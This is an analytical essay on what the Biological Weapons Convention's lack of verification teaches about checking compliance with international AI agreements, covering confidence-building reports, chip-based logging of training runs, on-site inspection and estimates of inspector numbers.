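# What the Biological Weapons Convention teaches about verifying international AI agreements

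## What does the Biological Weapons Convention lack, and what do AI writers cite it for?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty whose members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological or toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Nearly every state belongs. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the small UN office that serves the members, counts 189 members and four states that have signed but not ratified.

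The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no verification, meaning no agreed procedure for checking whether members keep its rules. It has no inspectors and no agency like those that monitor nuclear material and chemical plants. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then violated it on a very large scale. That history is why newer writing on international agreements about artificial intelligence cites the BWC. Governments that agreed to limit, say, the largest training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data) would each want to know that the others were complying, and researchers look to arms control for ways to check. The fullest treatment of the BWC in that literature presents it as a warning.

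### What members can do about a suspicion

The treaty has only fifteen articles. Article I contains the ban. Article II obliges members to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, Article III forbids them to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and Article IV requires each state to enforce the ban on its own territory. Sources differ slightly on whether the treaty also bans use. UNODA says the BWC "effectively prohibits" it, while the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that the ban on use comes from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the BWC reaffirms.

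Two articles deal with suspected cheating. Under Article V, as reproduced by the National Academies Press, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems", either directly or through UN procedures. A later review conference specified that a member can request a formal consultative meeting, to be held within 60 days, with a preparatory meeting within 30. The UNOG Library, the UN's library in Geneva, records two such requests in the treaty's history, from Cuba in 1997 and from Russia in 2022.

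Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, and it commits all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The Council has never used this power, according to the Arms Control Association. Each of its five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union, as one of the five, could have blocked an inquiry into itself. *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), published on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, calls Article V "vague" and adds that members have never elaborated what Article VI's references to the UN Charter and the Security Council mean in practice.

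Both articles depend on one member already suspecting another, and neither provides information that would give a member grounds for suspicion. Routine inspections or compulsory reports that somebody checks might provide it, but the treaty contains neither.

### Biopreparat

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the AI literature's fullest account of the Soviet violation. It dates the secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, so the programme began the year after the treaty opened for signature and continued for sixteen years after the treaty took effect. More than 50,000 people worked in its research and production facilities. They made and stockpiled enormous quantities of pathogens, including anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some for delivery by intercontinental ballistic missile.

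Western governments learned the extent of all this from defectors who described the programme to their intelligence agencies. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty entered into force, and Ken Alibek defected to the United States in 1992, only after the programme had ended. Boris Yeltsin later admitted a violation as president of Russia. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) mentions his admission in an appendix on how treaties end. The appendix also records that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and that Russia accuses the United States.

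### How AI writers use the case

Wasil and colleagues went to this history for lessons about AI. They chose five arrangements for controlling dual-use technologies, meaning technologies with both civilian and military uses. Besides the BWC, these were:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities;
- the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms;
- the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention;
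- the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate their export controls.

They ask what each agreement is for, what powers the responsible body has, who makes the decisions, and whether anyone has failed to comply. On powers, they say that BWC members rely on their own commitments and on information they volunteer, including annual reports that nobody checks. The members make decisions collectively and hold a review conference every five years. As an example of non-compliance, they cite Biopreparat.

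Their first lesson is that verification is essential. Inspection has been crucial to the IAEA, the OPCW and the START treaties, they write, whereas the BWC had none and a huge violation went undetected. They attribute this to the treaty's lack of robust verification and its dependence on self-reporting. They conclude that AI agreements will need strong methods for detecting cheating, and suggest on-site inspections, short-notice inspections when cheating is suspected, and continuous monitoring.

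The case for verification can also be made without the Soviet example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting itself alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Verification could therefore be crucial both to making agreements and to keeping them. The paper's framework started from one that the IAEA uses.

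*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites the BWC as an example of an exit clause. The treaty is of unlimited duration, but a member may withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" require it. None has ever done so. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's covert bioweapons program, suggests that part of this record reflects hidden violations rather than the treaty's durability. A state that can violate a treaty in secret has little reason to leave it, because membership barely constrains it and withdrawal would alert the other members.

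*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held about reducing mistrust between states over AI. It wrongly states that the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "all include mechanisms for third-party verification." The chemical treaty has the OPCW and the nuclear treaty has the IAEA, but the BWC has only Article VI, under which the Security Council can investigate after a member complains. This could loosely be called third-party verification, but the Council has never carried out such an investigation. The error does little harm to the workshop's own proposals, such as hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, but it would mislead anyone who took the three treaties as equally good precedents. It also overlooks the contrast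 between the treaties, on which Wasil and colleagues base their case.

Two of the more technical papers never mention the BWC. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs from logs kept on AI chips. His treaty precedents are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its IAEA inspections, and START. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, survey ten methods, from satellite imagery to chips that report their own misuse. They cite the IAEA's tamper-evident seals, the OPCW's visits to chemical plants, the 18 inspections a year under New START and the permanent monitoring of certain sites under START I. They leave out the BWC even though they say their reading covered verification in biosecurity, and even though all four of them also worked on *Governing dual-use technologies*, which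 came out soon afterwards and treats the BWC as a central warning.

A government may conclude from the BWC that it needs inspectors, but the convention has no inspection practice to copy. Nuclear agreements do, and a reader can learn from them how inspectors count warheads or seal containers. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains its choice of subject by counting more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, built up over fifty years. Baker finds only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also draws on agreements that have been implemented. One is the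 Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

Biopreparat shows that a very large programme could run for years under a treaty without inspectors, but not that inspectors would have found it. Judging that requires cases in which somebody had the right to inspect. Wasil and colleagues provide several, because they asked about non-compliance in every agreement they studied. The table arranges their five cases by how the non-compliance was discovered.

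| Arrangement | Means of checking | Breach or dispute | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An opposition group went public in 2002; inspections followed |
| START treaties | Inspections, satellites, data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in 2023 | Russia refused openly |
| OPCW | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | OPCW investigations |
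| Wassenaar Arrangement | None; members exchange information | Russia impeded updates to the control lists | Russia did so openly, under a consensus rule |
| BWC | None | Biopreparat | Defectors |

The study looked for failures, so every row of the table contains one, and the table cannot show whether verified agreements have fewer failures. It is more useful for showing how hidden programmes were discovered, and there the Iranian case is the one that complicates the main inference. Iran hid its programme from an agency whose job was to find such programmes, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a group that wanted to bring down the government, was the first to expose it publicly. In that respect Iran looks a lot like the Soviet Union, where people also revealed the programme.

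After the Iranian group spoke, IAEA inspectors went in, found Iran in violation of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and years of negotiation followed, leading to the 2015 nuclear deal. But when Pasechnik reached Britain, no international agency had the right to visit Soviet laboratories and check what he said. I think the more defensible lesson from the two cases is that inspectors, whether or not they discover a hidden programme, can turn an allegation into a finding that other governments will act on. Even then, the problem may not be resolved. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, and Wasil and colleagues describe the situation as still largely unresolved.

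Biology also makes inspection unusually hard, because the same materials, equipment and knowledge serve both vaccine and weapons research. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, expects any offensive programme to be hidden behind peaceful work. He thinks no available tool is guaranteed to prove a violation beyond dispute, but that combining several methods could build confidence. He expects the evidence to often fall well short of "beyond reasonable doubt", so governments will have to make a political judgement.

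The American ambassador Mahley was more pessimistic when the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. He said a cheating state could still hide significant work in facilities that the rules did not require it to declare. He was defending his government's refusal, which Wasil and colleagues elsewhere attribute to worries about proprietary information, so he was not a disinterested source. His doubt is still reasonable, and it applies directly to a state as determined as the Soviet Union.

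There is a decent case that inspections would have helped. Biopreparat had 50,000 people, production plants and missile-ready pathogens, so its managers would have had much more to hide from regular visits than the managers of a single laboratory. Inspections can also deter violations without finding any. Shavit assumes that an inspected party will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. If Soviet leaders reasoned like that, the prospect of visits might have kept Biopreparat smaller, or stopped it. Nobody can test this, because the visits never took place.

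The history does allow a rough test of the alternative, which is to wait for an insider to reveal a violation. AI researchers take insiders seriously as a source. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They say it is unclear how well whistleblowing works, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The survey of ten methods also includes whistleblowers, and its precedent is an American programme for reporting securities fraud. Pasechnik and Alibek would have been a closer precedent, since they exposed a state's violation of an arms control treaty.

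The two defectors would also have been a discouraging example. Biopreparat, which had more than 50,000 employees, had existed for sixteen years before the first of them defected. One case cannot establish a general rate, and an AI company's engineers may find it far easier to talk to outsiders than Soviet weapons scientists did. But Wasil and colleagues, in that survey, want verification to give early warning, which they define as detection before a cheat gains any meaningful advantage. By the time the first defector left in 1989, the Soviet Union had spent most of two decades building its programme.

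## Can an AI agreement rest on what states declare?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are expected to send one another reports each year on their own biological work. They agreed on these reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), at a review conference in 1986, eleven years after the treaty took effect, and the first ones arrived in 1987. Their official purpose is "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology (Feakes, 2023, *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*). Daniel Feakes headed the treaty's support unit, which collects the reports, when he wrote the paper.

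### Six forms that nobody checks

In a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) lists what the forms now cover:

- research centres and laboratories, and national programmes for defence against biological weapons;
- outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events that toxins cause;
- the publication of research results and the use of knowledge;
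- laws and regulations;
- past offensive or defensive programmes;
- factories that make vaccines.

More members file reports than ever before, but many still do not. The BWC Implementation Support Unit received a record 113 reports in 2024, and by 12 September 2025 it had received 108 for 2025, from a membership of 189. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, describes a steady rise since 2017 and suggests that uncertainty about what the system achieves may put some members off. The unit can do little except encourage them. On the *How to submit* page of its reporting portal, it sets a deadline of 15 April but tells members that a late report is much better than none.

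The unit's head gave members more detail in August 2025, in a briefing that appears in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Thirty-five members had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020. In many countries, the officials who compile the report have no legal power to demand information from other parts of government, so even an honest report may be incomplete. The unit had polled about 60 of these officials and found that only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59% hardly ever or never did. Outside researchers cannot fully make up for this, because members had restricted access to about 65% of the 2025 reports to each other. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) calls the system promising but criticizes its low participation, doubtful accuracy and lack of analysis.

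Even if every state took part and others read the reports carefully, the reports would not expose a violator. A state with a secret programme can leave a laboratory off the list, or list it and describe the work as vaccine research, and a reader who has only the form cannot detect either. The form on past programmes would reveal an offensive programme only if the government admitted to it. Biopreparat was fourteen years old when the first reports arrived in 1987, and Western governments had to wait two more years for a defector's account of it.

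The reports become more useful when a government has evidence from elsewhere. If a satellite image reveals a suspicious site, the government can look for it in the forms, and if it is missing, the other state has an omission to explain. But the CBM system does not supply that outside evidence. The support unit's head said in the same United Nations session that the CBMs are no substitute for verification and were not designed for judging compliance.

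Members have not changed the forms for the convention's confidence-building measures (CBMs) since 2011. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a working group provisionally agreed a text on the CBMs in August 2026, after looking for a balance between changes to the system and voluntary measures. The group had five working days left, in December, to settle its whole report. Better forms might make honest states easier to understand, but they would not give readers a new way to detect a false declaration.

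### How chips could test a declaration

Shavit's proposal for AI also begins with self-reporting. A developer, whom he calls the Prover, reports its training runs to a Verifier, which could be a foreign government or an international body. He suggests that reports on large runs could serve as a confidence-building measure between competitors. He adds a record made by the chips, which the Verifier can use to check the report.

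Suppose an agreement forbids training large models on code for breaking into computers. A company does it anyway and declares that it trained an ordinary language model. Under Shavit's design, that false declaration would have to pass several checks.

The earliest one happens on the chip, during training. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step. A large network does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause training and copy that portion to the developer's own storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights in the copy change. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because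 a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days.

The Verifier can later ask for the weights behind any hash, and the developer cannot substitute others, since they would produce a different hash. But a portion of a network's weights is meaningless on its own. To explain where it came from, the developer must keep a training transcript, which Shavit writes as T = {M, D, W}:

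- M is the information needed to repeat the run, including its settings and the seed for its random numbers;
- D is the training data, in the order in which the developer used it;
- W is a series of checkpoints, meaning copies of all the weights saved along the way.

Training is nearly deterministic, so the true transcript should lead to the weights in the snapshot. A different transcript would almost never do so by accident, because even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a portion of the snapshot could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values. The company in the example would therefore need an innocent-looking transcript that produces the same weights as its forbidden training run.

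To check the transcript, Shavit adapts proof-of-learning, a technique for establishing who trained a model. The Verifier picks pairs of checkpoints k training steps apart, W_i and W_(i+k), and repeats only the steps between them with the recorded data. This produces a new version of the later checkpoint, W′_(i+k). The Verifier accepts the segment if ‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε, where ε is a small tolerance that allows for hardware noise. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware variations would make the copy diverge from it.

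No company would hand its data and weights to a rival government for checking. The developer would first give the Verifier only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents. The developer would then load the real transcript onto a trusted cluster, an isolated set of chips that both sides accept as secure. The cluster would confirm that the transcript matches the hashes, and the Verifier would learn whether the segments passed. The same cluster can also run programs that check compliance with the rules directly, for instance by searching the data for forbidden code or testing what the finished model can do.

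All of this covers only the chips that the Verifier knows about. Shavit therefore proposes that an international group of governments count advanced chips as they leave the production line. Fewer than two dozen plants could make them in 2023. The group would then track the silicon through cutting and packaging, where facilities are more numerous, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Each finished chip has a unique number, which would be listed in a directory with its owner's name. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory to confirm that their owners still had them.

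The company in the example now has few ways to avoid detection. If it declares the true transcript, it reveals the forbidden data. If it disables the logging, it risks leaving physical marks on the chip, and if it hides chips, it has to explain a gap in the directory. It could also forge the transcript, which Shavit could not rule out.

### Can the Verifier recognise a forged transcript?

When Shavit wrote, researchers had already found ways to fool the original version of proof-of-learning, which is meant to protect a model's owner from an outsider who has the finished model and wants to claim it. Arms control is a harder case because the forger is the developer, who knows how the model was really trained and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the original run to disguise it.

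Some forgeries are simple. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot shows only the random numbers with which training starts. It could also report one long run as many short, permitted ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would block the second forgery by requiring every run to start from numbers that the Verifier can reproduce using a known generator and a short seed.

Shavit defined what a solution to more elaborate forgeries would have to achieve, and called it proof-of-training-transcript. The Verifier's test must accept a true transcript with high probability. The test is "J-efficient" if it runs in at most time J, and "F-hard" if nobody can, in less than time F, produce a substantially different transcript that it would very probably accept. A useful test needs a small J and a very large F. Shavit had no method that provably met this definition, and he left finding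 one to later work.

He proposed two partial remedies. The developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will apply, so the Verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot know what the snapshots will contain. This second remedy fits poorly with reinforcement learning, because a model can learn from its own attempts at tasks, and those data do not exist in advance. This is a large exception, since companies now train their leading models partly in this way.

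The problem was still open in July 2025, when Baker and colleagues listed developing tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved research task, giving proof-of-learning as the example. They expected technical verification methods to remain open to circumvention until researchers made substantial progress on such tasks. Shavit's scheme would still be much harder to cheat than a CBM form, since a liar has to produce terabytes of consistent numbers rather than a paragraph about vaccines. But without an estimate of F, a government cannot know how much protection that gives it against a rich and determined state.

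Another limit is that the chips that train AI models also run climate simulations and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from a chip which kind of work it was doing, and he accepts that some chips must be exempt from the logging until there is one. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the developer lets the Verifier monitor. A state that can choose which chips are monitored has some of the freedom that a BWC member has in choosing what to declare on its forms.

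Honest developers would also lose time whenever training paused for a snapshot, and they would have to store the checkpoints until the Verifier had finished with them. Shavit thinks an overhead of 1% would be far easier to impose than one of 20%, and he wants rougher, less demanding tests that could trigger the more demanding ones. A CBM report takes very little work by comparison. Only a third of the officials in the support unit's poll spent more than two weeks on theirs.

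### What nobody declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute (processing power) are what the developer says they are and comply with the rules. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, which means checking both for hidden work in known data centres and for secret data centres.

The division also helps explain why the CBMs are so weak, though the AI paper doesn't make that comparison. BWC members have no agreed way to check declared activities or to find hidden ones. Shavit's transcripts address declared uses, and his directory addresses hidden chips. He suggests that companies voluntarily publish hashed transcripts of their large runs as an interim step, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. A company that did so would be in much the same position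 as a state that files an accurate CBM report.

Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose could in principle cover both tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; untrustworthy suppliers |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
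| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate a data centre's total computing, which declared uses must add up to | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Accomplices may lie successfully |
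| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors can use the sensors to look for undeclared work without knowing what it is. If a data centre's power use implies far more computing than its owner has declared, the owner has to account for the difference. Some versions of the taps and sensors could also be added to existing hardware, whereas insecure chips might need replacing.

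Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would reinforce each other. This looks optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, since they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. But these layers need the least preparation, so if governments reached an agreement soon, they would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies while engineers finished the other layers.

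Biopreparat suggests that the six layers may not be fully independent. Pasechnik was both a whistleblower and a source for a foreign intelligence service, so two of the layers would have rested on one man. A state that frightens its scientists into silence also weakens whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of informants at the same time. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but an outside body probably could not offer much protection inside a police state. Power meters and chip logs do not depend on anyone's courage, so combining technical layers with human ones probably adds more security than combining human layers with each other.

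### Where counting chips stops helping

Compute is much better suited to declarations than pathogens are. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction. Bacteria multiply, so an inspector who accounts for every flask may learn little about what a lab will hold a few days later. Advanced chips can't multiply and come from a small number of factories. They are also expensive, and they need so much electricity and cooling that data centres buy most of them. A Verifier that starts at the factories can count all the chips except those already sold and check owners' declarations against that total, which has no equivalent under the BWC.

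The advantage applies to large training runs. People can train small models on ordinary gaming hardware, and they can adapt an existing large model with far less computing than its original training took. Shavit leaves both outside his system, partly because detecting them would mean policing private citizens' computers, which he considers unacceptable. He also expects more efficient algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. Models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold would then fall below it. He responds that the runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which should stay large enough to detect.

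Like a pathogen, a finished model can be copied without detection. Shavit points out that anyone who has the weights can do this and run the model on consumer chips, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one. A directory of chips could help the Verifier find out who is training a very large model, but it would be of little use for finding out who has a copy of a finished one.

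## How much on-site access and how many inspectors would an AI agreement need?

An agreement that relied on chip logs would still need inspectors. Shavit expects that a determined government could falsify the logs, but that physically examining the chips would usually reveal the tampering. Someone would have to let the inspectors in or hand over the chips, and states have often refused that sort of access.

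### Why access is hard in biology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains such refusals by two features of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how much military and civilian production differ, how states deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

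If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, other states need to inspect it closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection is risky because inspectors will see a great deal that is unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They rated 24 technologies on both features and compared the results with the agreements that states had made or failed to make. Four of their cases show the pattern.

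| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | What states agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits without inspections at first, with inspections later |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that each state checked through its own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Intrusive IAEA inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | The BWC, with no verification |

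Missile talks between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much it can matter whether military and civilian technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets on well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles.

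Biotechnology has no equivalent of missile silos, and civilian industry uses it in many parts of the economy. Inspectors with enough access to tell a weapons programme from a vaccine plant might also learn a company's trade secrets.

The theory explains the BWC's lack of verification better than it explains the treaty's existence. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements in the dead zone to fail, yet nearly every state has joined this one. They count the treaty as support for their theory because its verification problems made it a flawed institution. Chemical and biological technology are also more alike than their coding suggests. They describe both kinds of agent as niche weapons with widespread civilian counterparts, but place only biotechnology in the dead zone. Chemical companies also worried about trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections, but their governments still created an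 inspectorate. The technology alone therefore probably doesn't explain why there is no inspectorate for biology.

### What inspectors can give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the danger of inspection at the centre of a formal model. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants to know whether it is doing so. Suppose B admits no inspectors, so that A has only its spies and satellites. A deal can then hold only if

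δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. Success would give B a conflict payoff of W_n^B, compared with V_p^B if the deal collapsed. On the left, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can offer B up to that much for complying. The square bracket is the chance that B loses this reward, either because its new weapons become known or because A detects a failed attempt, which happens with probability τ_c. δ discounts the future.

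Inspectors raise the chance of detection, which makes cheating less attractive. In the model, however, adding inspectors can't make every deal work, because they may also learn things that would help the inspecting state, A, in a war against B, such as where B's forces are weak. A might then do better by abandoning the deal and exploiting what it has learned, so B has reason to keep the inspectors out. If B can't reassure A without exposing itself to this risk, no deal is possible.

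Coe and Vaynman's most useful case for AI is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war. Shavit compares verification to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. That rule may work for a company facing its own regulator, but between hostile governments an innocent party may also refuse, so an agency that applied it would sometimes be wrong.

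### Between missiles and biology

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because inspectors could distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones only by examining their code in depth. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid part of this problem because it would apply to military and civilian runs alike. Inspectors would have to establish how large a run was, but not necessarily its purpose. The problem would return if the rules also covered what a model learned from its data.

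Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is less pessimistic in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He writes that frontier computing "sits uneasily between" missiles and biology. A large cluster of chips is relatively easy to watch, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checked the cluster's chips, network and workload could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

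Daley worries most about a feedback loop. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see. This leaves the other side less certain, and opponents of the agreement there use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government fear espionage even more. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can spot a forbidden run in the monitoring data can also extract more secrets from it.

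Daley's remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question separately from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that filterability could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The loop is also conjecture, since no AI agreement exists in which to observe it. Evidence from the Cold War suggests that governments can sometimes escape it. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the risk of exposure mild.

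Shavit proposes a modest version of the same remedy. A state that does not want foreigners in its data centres could remove the storage from its servers and send the selected chips to a neutral site. Inspectors would then see the chips but not the building, its network or its other work.

### What the inspectors would do

In their survey of verification methods, Wasil and colleagues propose inspections at three kinds of site:

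- At data centres, inspectors would match chip identifiers to the declared inventory, read the activity logs, check total computing power and look for tampering.
- At chip factories, they would estimate output from the floor space and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They would also take chips off the production line to confirm that any required monitoring features were present.
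- At AI developers, they would review code, check that safety measures were in place and interview staff.

Each has an obvious workaround. An owner could hide hardware or falsify logs, a manufacturer could conceal a production line, and a developer could move the forbidden work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

Inspectors could make routine visits, stay permanently or arrive at short notice on suspicion. Permanent monitoring takes a lot of people. Thirty American inspectors lived beside one Soviet missile factory, at Votkinsk, for thirteen years to watch the trucks that left it, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Visits on suspicion need fewer people, but a government has to make the accusation. The chemical weapons inspectorate can begin such a visit within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected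 state can't refuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that governments have not requested these inspections when the suspected state had a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

Much of the technology for monitoring AI is immature, but Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for it. They thought that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away. Inspectors could start sooner by counting the chips in declared data centres, returning to check random samples, and installing cameras to show that none had been removed. Governments could make this easier by moving their AI chips into fewer buildings.

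On-site access can also help inspectors rule out some uses of the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a finished language model and send out its text, but not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code, which is close to what Daley asks for.

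Inspectors can count chips but can't see what the chips are computing, so Scher and Thiergart, like Shavit, still want a trusted cluster to re-run part of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their substitution therefore saves engineering time by asking governments for more access, which Coe and Vaynman find is what governments are least willing to give.

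### How many chips would they have to check?

Shavit's scheme doesn't require inspectors to examine every chip. They need only find one chip that took part in a forbidden run and logged a fingerprint of the model's weights. He calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the size limit on training runs in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips. T is the length of the run in days, T_m is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

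In this example, the limit is 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount of computing used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and T and T_m are both 30 days. At Shavit's assumed speed, a training run at the limit would occupy 222 of the chips, or 0.222%, for 30 days. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so each of the 222 has a 95% chance of having logged at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.211% chance of providing evidence.

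The chance that inspecting s chips detects nothing is (1 − 0.00211)^s, which falls to 10% at about 1,090 chips. Inspectors would have to check that many every month to have a 90% chance of detection, or about 13,300 a year, which is 13% of the owner's stock.

Larger training runs occupy more chips, so they are easier to find. For a worldwide system, Shavit assumes a limit of about 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

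With Shavit's settings, the formula reduces to roughly 884 × aC/H chips a year if the run uses a small share of the stock. The workload depends on the world's total computing power relative to the limit, whether that power grows through more chips or faster ones. An update for 2026 has to be conditional, because nobody keeps a central register of AI chips and, as Scher and Thiergart note, public estimates are often very uncertain. The figures below assume the world has ten times the computing power Shavit allowed for and keep his other assumptions.

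| Limit on a training run | Shavit's assumed world stock | Ten times that computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 229,000 chips a year; 229 inspectors | 2.29 million chips; 2,290 inspectors |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 chips; 23 inspectors | 229,000 chips; 229 inspectors |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,300 chips; 2 or 3 inspectors | 23,000 chips; 23 inspectors |

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP. If governments fixed a limit at that level and computing power then grew tenfold, they would need about eight times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. Raising the limit in step with computing power would keep the inspection workload the same, but would allow developers to train much larger models.

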